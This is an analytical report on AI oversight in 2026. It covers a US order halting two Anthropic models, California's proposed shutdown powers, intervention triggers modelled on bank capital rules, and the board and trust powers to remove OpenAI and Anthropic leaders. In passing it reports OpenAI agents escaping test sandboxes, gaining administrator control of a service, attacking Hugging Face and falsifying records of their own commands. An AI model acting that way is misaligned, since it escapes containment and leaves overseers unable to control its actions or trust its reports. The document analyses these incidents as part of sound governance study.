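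The government had a serious security case for what it did. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only safeguards keep Fable's users from using that ability, and if those safeguards failed badly, attackers could use the model immediately. A regulator that had to publish a draft rule and wait for comments would act months too late. Sacks says the government also asked for a fix before it issued an order. Some critics accept the security concern. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, Dean Ball, a former White House official who helped write the administration's AI strategy, considers the fears legitimate. De Mooy finds security reviews before release reasonable in principle.

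The objections are mostly about how the government used its power. Ball argues that the government had created a licensing system in which nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. Four members of the House, two from each party, sent the Commerce Secretary twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, what would lead it to lift the order and who would decide. Anthropic would have needed these answers on 12 June to contest the order or get it lifted.

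The order also had side effects that a better process might have caught. Rozenshtein notes that excluding foreign staff could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Hospitals, banks and universities that relied on the models lost access without warning, and De Mooy argues that they could not tell when or how it might return.

The available evidence suggests that the weakness behind the order was minor, since attackers could have got the same result from cheaper models that stayed online. But nearly all of that evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the weakness being seen as minor. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but the government has published no technical findings of its own. A stop of a few days while experts checked Amazon's report would be fairly easy to defend, but an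 order with no end date and no stated conditions for lifting it is much harder to defend.

Secrecy also makes it hard to rule out a political motive. In February and March the administration had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A federal judge ruled against those measures in August. The ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes the government's supporting record as "slim". Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports that a separate case was still pending in an appeals court. These events don't prove that the Fable order was a punishment, but published criteria would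 have let outsiders check whether the government was treating Anthropic the same way as its rivals.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a company can't challenge the government in court if the government never has to publish its reasons. The supply-chain case suggests this is overstated, because the government had to submit its record to a judge, who temporarily blocked the measures early on. Still, the final ruling took about six months, while the Fable order lasted only 18 days.

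The administration may well act this way again. According to Cato, Emil Michael, vice-chair of the White House task force on AI, has said the administration would probably use export controls against a company that does not "cooperate". De Mooy reported in August that the White House planned to keep its testing framework secret. She proposes a fixed time limit on reviews, after which the company could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons.

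### California's proposed shutdown orders

On 18 November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations from a panel of four experts he had convened under a September executive order. The panel wants state officials to be able to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous AI system in an emergency. According to CalMatters, the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers would also have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down. That requirement is sensible because a shutdown order achieves little if the company cannot carry it out, and OpenAI's agents had gained administrator-level control of one of its internal services before staff took it offline.

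A shutdown power would depend heavily on the panel's proposals for licensed auditors and 48-hour incident reports, because officials can't stop a system they don't know about. According to the governor's announcement, published in Random Length News, independent testing would continue through training, development and deployment. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors. This would let California intervene in work done entirely inside a company, whereas an order like the one against Fable mainly affects access to a finished model.

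None of these recommendations is law yet. Legislators can propose bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Anthropic welcomed the report's attention to independent evaluation.

A future bill will have to define an emergency. The panel considered only catastrophic risk. If legislators keep the high threshold that state law sets for catastrophic risk, the emergency power probably won't cover an incident like the Hugging Face attack. Officials would then have to rely on slower methods, such as the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI the same week over cyberattacks by its agents.

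### Regulating the company instead of the model

The Fable order applied to two named models, and Anthropic's other models stayed online. A year earlier, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) had proposed that regulators concentrate on companies instead. Under entity-based regulation, a law would apply to a developer because of the company's characteristics, such as spending more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. The paper compares this approach to the rules for banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly.

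Critics of rules that start from the model make two main objections. The first is that technical thresholds go out of date. SB 1047, a Californian bill from 2024 that never became law, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold like that eventually covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. The second is that risk increasingly depends on the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, so a model that is harmless in a chat window can be dangerous as an agent with access to tools.

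An entity-based law could also cover how a developer runs its business, such as how it protects its research secrets or watches for insiders who might sabotage safety-critical systems. In the Hugging Face case, such a law could have let a regulator examine failures such as the gaps in monitoring and the decision to resume tests too soon, without asking whether the prototype counted as a product.

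But spending is only a rough guide to danger. De Mooy warns that more efficient methods can produce capable models below a computing threshold. A spending threshold has the same weakness, since a small company could build a dangerous model cheaply and escape the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models would still have a role. They take no position on what a regulator should be able to require, so their proposal specifies which companies a law would cover but not whether anyone could order them to stop.

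### Whether these powers reach a developer's leaders

None of these powers allows a government to remove the people who run an AI developer. The AI Act comes closest to mentioning them when it requires a company's authorised representatives to hand over information and provide access, but they act on the company's behalf, and the company pays any fine. The Commerce Department's letter threatened penalties for disobeying the order, not for running the company badly. California's shutdown orders would apply to AI systems. An entity-based law could include rules about managers, as banking law does, but Ball and Ramakrishnan do not propose any.

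Governments can take away a model on much weaker grounds than they would need to punish anyone. The Commerce Department did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a rule, and Article 93 lets the Commission restrict a model without finding its developer at fault.

Leaders may still suffer indirectly. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in June, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, observed that the risk of another shutdown could interfere with the sale. A board might blame its chief executive for losing the company's best model for 18 days. But the directors would not know whether the model had been unsafe or the executive had merely annoyed the government, because the government never published its evidence.

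## Deciding in advance what triggers intervention

No published conditions set out when the order against Fable could be imposed or lifted. A trigger avoids that problem because it is a condition, written in advance, that starts a review or an intervention as soon as it is met. For example, a contract could require that if an AI agent escapes from a test, all tests of that kind stop until an outsider establishes how it got out.

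The alternative is to let overseers judge each case as it arises. They can then take account of things nobody foresaw, which triggers set in advance can't cover. But overseers who are free to wait often do, particularly when the evidence is incomplete and the company objects. American bank supervisors have worked under both approaches.

### How the triggers for banks work

In 1991 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, examined 72 cases in which regulators had found unsafe practices at banks. The regulators had wide discretion and preferred to cooperate with the banks. GAO concluded that in 37 of the cases the regulators should have used stronger measures. In those cases, either the regulators knew what was causing the problem and it remained uncorrected, or the bank had a history of ignoring orders or breaking rules.

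The same year, Congress passed a law that requires "prompt corrective action", now in title 12 of the U.S. Code. Its triggers depend on a bank's capital, which is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold all its assets and repaid all its debts. Losses reduce capital first, so a bank with very little capital may soon be unable to repay its depositors. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures those deposits, and its fund then bears the loss.

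The law sorts banks into five categories. The ratios below currently apply to national banks and come from *Prompt Corrective Action* (2013) in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

| Category | Total capital | Tier 1 capital | Common equity | Leverage | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 8% or more | 6.5% or more | 5% or more | No dividends that would leave the bank undercapitalised |
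| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 6% or more | 4.5% or more | 4% or more | Also limits on deposits raised through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | Below 6% | Below 4.5% | Below 4% | A recovery plan within 45 days, no dividends, and limits on growth, acquisitions and new business |
| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Below 4% | Below 3% | Below 3% | The regulator must take at least one stronger measure, such as ordering a share sale or dismissing executives. Bonuses need its approval |
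| Critically undercapitalised (tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less) | – | – | – | – | The regulator must appoint a receiver within 90 days or justify another course in writing |

The first three ratios compare capital, defined more narrowly each time, with the bank's risk-weighted assets. The leverage ratio compares Tier 1 capital with unweighted assets. A bank that fails any one test drops into the lower category. The largest banks face an additional leverage test.

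The regulator has less freedom to wait as a bank's capital falls. Once the bank is critically undercapitalised, the regulator needs a special reason only if it wants to keep the bank open. A decision to try an alternative to closure lapses after 90 days unless the regulator makes it again. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised after about a year, the regulator must appoint a receiver, unless the bank meets several conditions and the heads of two agencies certify that it is viable.

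Regulators keep some discretion to act earlier. If a bank is in an unsafe condition, or has not fixed a poor rating in an area such as management, they can treat it much as if it were one category lower, but they cannot move it into the lowest category this way.

If a bank's failure costs the insurance fund more than $50 million, the law also usually requires the regulator's inspector general to report within six months on why it happened and how well the regulator supervised the bank.

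### Dismissing bankers who did nothing wrong

The same law lets regulators remove a bank's leaders for the bank's poor performance, without having to find that they did anything wrong. Regulators can order a significantly undercapitalised bank to dismiss any director or senior executive who had held office for more than 180 days before the bank became undercapitalised. They can do the same at any undercapitalised bank if they decide it is necessary.

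According to the FDIC's enforcement manual (*Prompt Corrective Action*, 2022), the agency can order the dismissal of someone who has not harmed the bank. Its example is an executive who has been unable to restore the bank's capital and whose departure would let the bank hire someone better qualified. The 180-day rule protects newcomers, presumably because few people would agree to rescue a failing bank if they could lose the job immediately for its existing problems.

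Ordinary removal, under section 1818(e) of the U.S. Code, requires much more:

| | Dismissal for low capital | Ordinary removal |
|---|---|---|
| What the regulator must find | The bank's capital is below the threshold | Misconduct that caused or risked harm, or benefited the person, and that involved dishonesty or disregard for the bank's safety |
| Who must prove the case | The executive, who must show that staying would materially strengthen the bank's recovery | The regulator |
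| When the hearing takes place | Within 30 days of the executive's appeal, after the dismissal | Before the removal, though the regulator can suspend the person in the meantime |
| Effect on the person's career | Loses the job at that bank | Cannot work at any insured bank without regulators' consent |

Misconduct here means breaking a law or a regulator's order, engaging in an unsafe practice, or breaching a duty to the bank. Most cases involve dishonesty, but the FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* (2022) explains that something close to recklessness is enough.

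Dismissal for low capital is easier to order, but it does less damage to the person. The regulator decides only that the bank needs someone else, and the executive can take a job at another bank. This makes it easier to defend putting the burden of proof on the executive, which would be harsh if the order ended a career. Congress included an almost identical power in the law on government-backed mortgage companies.

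No law or developer's framework discussed so far contains a comparable trigger for dismissing an AI company's leaders. Writing one would require a measure of failure that overseers accept as readily as bank regulators accept capital ratios. A count of serious incidents is the obvious candidate, though a high count could reflect bad luck rather than bad management.

### Whether the rule made supervisors act sooner

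The early results looked good. GAO reported in 2007 that regulators had generally followed the law in the cases it reviewed. The number of banks in the three lowest categories fell from 1,235 in 1992 to 14 in 2005. But the economy was strong for much of that time, so the rule may have had little to do with the decline.

The financial crisis was a harder test, and the results were poor. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that 569 banks fell into the three lowest categories between January 2006 and September 2010. Of these, 270 failed, and only 30 were open and healthy again by the end of the period. All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money. The median loss was 27.7% of the bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without crossing a threshold first. After GAO adjusted for the banks' financial condition, the difference was 1 to 3 percentage points and not statistically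 significant.

The main problem was that a bank's capital falls long after its loans go bad and its managers make mistakes. Nearly half the banks failed after two quarters or less below the threshold. GAO found that other measures, such as the quality of a bank's loans and how easily it could raise cash, also helped to predict failure, and it recommended that regulators consider adding earlier triggers.

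Regulators had been free to act before the trigger. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for over a year. But in many cases regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank failed or crossed the threshold. So the crisis is evidence against relying on discretion as well as against relying on a late trigger.

The rule probably did more good than the loss figures show. Regulators told GAO that it helped state officials close banks despite heavy pressure to wait, and officials at three of the four federal regulators valued the power to dismiss executives. FDIC officials also said that banks hold extra capital to stay clear of the thresholds. That benefit wouldn't appear in a comparison of banks that failed anyway.

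*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) provides better evidence on the value of acting sooner. Federal and state examiners take turns at some American banks, and the federal ones tend to be stricter, so it was close to random which banks had a strict examiner early in the crisis. Banks under stricter supervision were more likely to fail, but supervisors closed them about a year sooner and at a lower cost to the insurance fund. The drawback was that these banks lent less, including in types of lending with relatively low default rates.

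All these banks were subject to the same capital rule, so the study shows that the rule's effect depends heavily on who applies it. It also finds that only around a quarter of the banks that failed between 2000 and 2023 had faced formal prompt corrective action before failing, possibly because the formal requirements are strict.

### Credit Suisse and the limits of a single measure

Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over Credit Suisse. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that it expressed concerns about the bank for years and used many of those powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in March 2023, and FINMA said afterwards that it needed stronger powers. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that a regulator must also use the powers it has.

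An American-style capital trigger would not have forced FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, to act on Credit Suisse. On 15 March 2023, four days before the announcement that UBS would take over the bank, FINMA and the Swiss central bank stated that it met its capital requirements. Customers had been withdrawing their money after years of scandals and losses. A useful trigger would have had to measure something else, such as the number of serious problems FINMA had found that the bank had not fixed.

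The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission built its system around findings of this kind. Reactor licences last for decades, so the commission needs a way to respond between renewals. Under the action matrix it introduced in 2000, it rates inspectors' findings and operator-reported figures green, white, yellow or red, in rising order of importance for safety. These colours determine which of five columns a plant falls into. A single white leads to an extra inspection, a yellow to a broader one, and a red to a much larger investigation. A plant in the last column may not operate.

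A serious finding can move a plant within the matrix on its own, so intervention doesn't have to wait for one slow-moving number to change. Officials still use judgement, because they decide how serious a finding is and can depart from the matrix with approval from senior staff. The commission later raised from two to three the number of white findings in one area of safety that trigger the broader inspection.

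### AI developers' own triggers

The triggers in AI developers' safety frameworks are looser. The wording on pausing is hedged, and Stelling and colleagues found in their December 2025 scoring that most frameworks were vague about what would trigger a response and what the response would be.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often depend on words like "severe", with no way to measure whether a model has reached the threshold. Companies also tend to promise to develop safeguards without saying what the safeguards will be, and they often leave unclear who makes the final decision or who could veto it.

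Several frameworks measure risk relative to what competitors are doing. A company might decide that releasing a dangerous model adds little risk because a rival has already released one. This reasoning has some merit, but it means that one company's low standards can lower everyone else's. Bank regulators, by contrast, don't reduce one bank's capital requirement because another bank is short of capital.

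Companies can also rewrite their triggers. Stelling and colleagues found that some had weakened their commitments without clear justification. OpenAI's rule on halting development at the Critical level is firmer than most, but OpenAI began rewriting the framework once it found that Astra might have reached that level.

### Reassessment under the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice requires a company that has signed its safety chapter to assess its own framework at least every twelve months. The company must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or its adherence to it, is no longer adequate. The Code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents and near misses involving the company's models or similar ones.

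Separate triggers apply to each model. The company must update its risk report to the AI Office if something materially undermines its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. This could happen because of further training, access to new tools, or a change in how people use the model. If the company makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. Its most capable models generally need an updated report every six months, even if nothing triggers one sooner.

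Including near misses matters because the message board that OpenAI's responders found on 27 June 2026 was arguably one. The phrase "similar models" could also extend the duty to other developers after one company has an accident. Anthropic searched its old test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure, and such a rule could make that kind of check routine.

But the company judges for itself whether it has reasonable grounds, and OpenAI's leaders did not understand in June what their staff had found. The trigger also leads only to a reassessment by the company. If that reassessment is too generous, the Commission would have to use its own powers to restrict or withdraw the model.

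### A supervisor with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving an outsider the power to order a stop. Each developer would host an independent team, paid from a pooled fund, with the same access as employees. The team would take a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, and then to an independent body outside the company, with a time limit at each step.

The person holding the stop authority would not report to the chief executive. They could use it against a short, published list of actions:

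- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of ability
- letting autonomous agents operate outside a sandbox, the closed environment used for testing

The proposal also sets out rules that were missing from the Fable order. The contract would specify what evidence a stop requires and how long the stop lasts. In an emergency the supervisor could order a short stop, which only the independent body could extend. The developer would have the right to a fast appeal. Anyone who overrode a stop would have to give a reason, which would become public along with their name. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act, so that others could review them, much as inspectors general do after expensive bank failures.

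Under these rules, Anthropic would have known on 12 June what it had to disprove and when the order would lapse unless someone outside the department renewed it. The list of actions fits the Hugging Face incident less well. OpenAI decided on 7 July to restart tests in a sandbox that had already failed, but it never decided to let its agents out. A supervisor who followed the list literally might have had no power to object, so the escape itself would be a better trigger.

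None of this exists yet, including the independent body. Rosenbacke and colleagues want to begin with publication, including how long each model took to build and check, and add the stop later by contract. They admit that a contract is weakest when it matters most, because a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work abroad. They also worry that the first company to sign would fall behind its rivals, so the stops on training and release would take effect only once a set number of developers had signed. They think a lasting system will need legislation.

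### Gaming the trigger

Rosenbacke and colleagues anticipate the objection that companies will game any fixed trigger or make sure it never applies. They warn that a developer could agree to a stop authority and then negotiate a list of triggers that never bind. They also accept that a rule still leaves discretion, which moves to the people who define the condition and decide whether events have met it.

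Evidence from banking partly supports the objection. Banks can look healthier on paper than they are, and Correia and colleagues find that banks often revise their accounts just after an examination. These revisions can explain up to half of the fall in a failing bank's capital over its last five years. The capital trigger works as well as it does because outside examiners check the banks' figures. Without them, many banks would presumably have crossed the thresholds later.

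AI developers run most of the tests that determine whether a model has reached a threshold, and they can influence the result by choosing which tests to run and how hard to push the model. The models can distort the evidence too, as OpenAI's agents did when they falsified records of their own commands. A trigger based on a developer's own test scores would therefore be easy to game. A trigger based on an event that others can see, such as an intrusion into another company's systems, would be harder to game but would often come too late. A trigger based on an escape that outside evaluators confirm would fall between the two on both counts, provided the evaluators have enough access to notice the escape.

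A trigger set too high to ever fire can be hard to recognise, because a trigger that works well may also fire rarely. Banks, for example, keep extra capital to avoid falling below the thresholds for intervention. One way to tell the two apart is to check, before adopting a trigger, whether it would have fired in past incidents. By this test, the narrow legal definitions of a critical safety incident in California and New York seem to set the threshold too high, because the Hugging Face attack might not have met them.

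A trigger can also be set too low. It would then interrupt safe work, and developers would press for exceptions until it rarely applied. A low trigger does less harm if the first response is mild. A confirmed escape could automatically pause one kind of test for a few days, while people who understand the system decide whether to extend the pause. If they let the tests resume, they would have to publish their reasons. Under such a rule, OpenAI could still have restarted its tests on 7 July, but someone would first have had to explain in writing why the agents would not escape again.

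## How boards, foundations and trusts remove an AI company's leaders

Pausing a test for a few days does not remove the people who approved it. Bank regulators can order a failing bank to dismiss its executives, but no government has that power over an AI developer, so removal depends on who controls the company. Normally the board can dismiss the chief executive, and shareholders can remove the directors. OpenAI and Anthropic have instead given control of their boards to a separate body that is meant to protect the public.

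### Removal under Delaware law

Both companies are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law treats officers and directors differently. A majority of directors can normally dismiss an officer, including the chief executive, at any time and for any reason, though an employment contract may entitle the officer to severance pay. Courts rarely second-guess such a decision unless the directors had a conflict of interest or acted in bad faith.

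Under section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law, the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove any director, or the whole board, "with or without cause". If one class of shares elects particular directors, only that class can remove them without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders can remove them only for cause, unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

The law does not define cause. In *Campbell v. Loew's*, a 1957 case about a fight for control of a film company, Delaware's Court of Chancery held that a planned campaign of harassment by two directors would be cause for removal, but that failing to cooperate with the president's business plan would not. The court also held that directors facing removal for cause must receive specific charges and a chance to answer them. Cause is therefore close to misconduct. Removal without cause can be for poor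 performance or for any other reason, including a bad one.

Directors of an ordinary company can't vote a colleague off the board. They can ask Delaware's Court of Chancery to remove a director, but only after a felony conviction or a court finding of disloyalty connected with the director's duties. A nonprofit without shareholders can adopt different rules, and in 2023 OpenAI's board removed two of its own members.

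### OpenAI dismisses its chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members and controlled the whole business. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion, but neither it nor any other investor had a vote. On 17 November, four directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher in AI policy. They also removed the chair, Greg Brockman, from the board but wanted him to stay as OpenAI's president.

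The board announced, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". It said this had made it harder for the directors to do their job and that they no longer had confidence in him.

Brockman resigned the same day. Investors and senior staff pressed for Altman's return over the weekend, and on Sunday night the board appointed its second interim chief executive in three days, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join the two men at Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed. Employees had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because the crisis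 threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their board seats. D'Angelo kept his, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted quickly and had not warned important stakeholders, investigated fully or let Altman respond. Altman rejoined the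 board on the day the summary appeared.

The directors' account became public slowly. In a May 2024 interview, Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that he had written the other directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Employees had seen none of this when they decided whether to sign the letter.

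### Why the dismissal did not last

WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, which is narrower than clearing him. The board was free to keep him or dismiss him, and it did not have to prove anything before dismissing him.

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Sam Altman, but they lacked the support of the staff, who could leave and without whom the company was worth little. The reason the directors gave made that support harder to win. They said Altman had not been consistently candid with them, which amounted to an accusation of dishonesty, so employees and investors wanted to see the evidence. Legally, the board was relying on its loss of confidence in him, for which it needed no evidence, but its public statement sounded like a charge of misconduct. It could hardly have cited poor results instead, because ChatGPT, then less than a year old, had made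 OpenAI the best-known AI company in the world.

The episode suggests that a board removing a popular chief executive needs a reason that people outside the boardroom can check. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 would have been much easier to explain than a loss of trust, because nobody disputes that it happened. But one case can't show that boards must prove misconduct. These directors made mistakes that others could avoid, such as failing to prepare Microsoft or choose a successor who would stand by the decision. The staff also had an unusually good alternative, since a company with plenty of computing power had offered them jobs.

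### The 2025 agreements on OpenAI's structure

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance investors' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, agreed not to object in return for commitments.

OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the OpenAI Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and the power to remove them. According to OpenAI's description of its structure, reproduced by the Longterm Wiki, the foundation can replace directors "at any time". The foundation therefore does not need to prove misconduct. Delaware obtained matching commitments, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

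Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that shareholders, as well as the foundation, can remove directors. Shareholders need a two-thirds vote, and those other than the foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The campaign worries that investors could use this power against directors who take the mission too seriously. That would be difficult at first, because the foundation held 26% of the common equity at the time. If votes followed equity and the foundation opposed a removal, about 90% of the remaining votes would have had to support it. The foundation would also choose the replacement.

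These powers last as long as the foundation keeps a special class of shares, and the foundation's own board decides whether to give them up. The foundation must give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to a change of control or a material cut in the rights those shares carry. OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants the company to confirm that the foundation's powers will survive.

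OpenAI has also committed its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and to ignore shareholders' financial interests. This could matter if the board ever considers dismissing Altman again. If dismissing a chief executive over a safety failure counts as such an issue, directors could not keep him merely because investors would lose money. But OpenAI has not publicly defined these issues.

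### The Safety and Security Committee

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, but it cannot dismiss anyone. The California agreement gives it an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The agreement also lets the committee require precautions, including halting a release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

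It is less clear whether the committee can halt a test. The agreement gives releases as its example, but the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never meant for release. The approval right might have covered the decision to restart testing on 7 July, since the committee's remit includes model development. Neither the contract that defines the right nor the 2024 board document that sets out the committee's authority is public.

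The committee's two formal requests to delay a model show that its power is real. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that OpenAI had not resisted when the committee used its authority. In the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, he did not say which models were involved or what had worried the committee, so it is hard to judge whether these were difficult decisions or short delays that mattered little to OpenAI.

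Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the resources to do its job. Its members are part-time directors, and the campaign found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. As of September 2026 the foundation had no chief executive, although it had hired people to give away money. The committee can overrule the company on safety, yet Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

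### The same people on both boards

When OpenAI completed its restructuring, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. The agreements required at least one more such director within a year. The foundation appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. Christiano led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he also joined the Safety and Security Committee and can observe the company's board meetings without voting. He advises CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, but will stay out of its work on OpenAI and out of all its model evaluations.

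Christiano is a serious appointment because he has spent years studying how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. But *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site that grades the company's compliance, notes that nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on the company's board too. If most of these nine lost confidence in Altman, they could dismiss him through the company's board without using the foundation's powers. If the nine still supported him, Kolter and Christiano could not outvote them. The foundation's power to remove directors would matter most if the company's board were failing, but nearly all the people deciding whether to use it would be judging their own performance.

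Some directors also have business reasons to avoid a confrontation. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. These ties don't show that any director has acted improperly, but they make it harder to trust a decision to keep the current leaders, especially when the board explains so little.

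OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due in October, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to state when the committee had used its powers, whether anyone had told it about the agents' earlier escapes, and what staff it had.

### Asking a court to step in

The attorneys general may be able to step in when a board won't act. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Not For Private Gain argues that, in principle, the attorneys general could intervene if the foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who were undermining the mission. They would presumably have to show that the foundation's directors had breached their duties, so poor results alone would not be enough.

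California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued both OpenAI's foundation and the company in November 2026, under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it refused to give investigators detailed information about these incidents. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from risky practices. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

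A private lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, had already reached trial in the spring. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was an early donor and owns a competitor, accused its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. The case did not remove them, and Altman was still chief executive and a director in the autumn. But it made OpenAI's insiders answer questions under oath, and much of what outsiders know about oversight at the company comes from the case. Sutskever described his memo in a deposition, and Kolter and Taylor testified at the trial.

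### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, set up its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust is meant to have five trustees with expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements prevent trustees from having a financial interest in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

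The trust holds a single Class T share that lets it elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors. It cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei (NDTV Profit, *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*). To remove him, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had elected to vote him out, or replace them with directors who would.

That only works if the trust keeps its seats filled. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in October, shortly before the company sold shares to the public. The trust could elect four of the seven directors, but it had filled only three of those seats. Shareholders had chosen the other three directors, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The chief executive could break a tie. The trust could have filled its empty seat, but until it did, its directors could not outvote the rest of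 the board.

The public offering added a second centre of power, Founder LLC, which Anthropic's seven founders control. It holds one Class F share with 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the directors the trust doesn't choose. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so four can decide. The founders can sell or give away their other shares without losing this power. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the structure could make it harder for shareholders to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

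Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' control ends once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of them as members for 90 days. With three left, two people could direct a majority of the votes. After the founders' share disappears, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Unless Anthropic's charter provides otherwise, Delaware law would then allow ordinary shareholders to remove directors only for cause. They would lose the right to remove a director for poor performance at the same time as they gained a larger say in elections.

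### Who can overrule the trust

The power of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no end date, but under the original rules a large enough majority of shareholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The required majority would grow over time. The trust's outside counsel, who described these rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, called the shareholders' power "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees' actions.

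The 2026 rules are harder to establish because the trust agreement is not public. loops found nothing in the company's pre-offering charter that let shareholders override the trust, and inferred that any such rule must be in the agreement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees hold their own class of shares, with votes on a limited set of matters.

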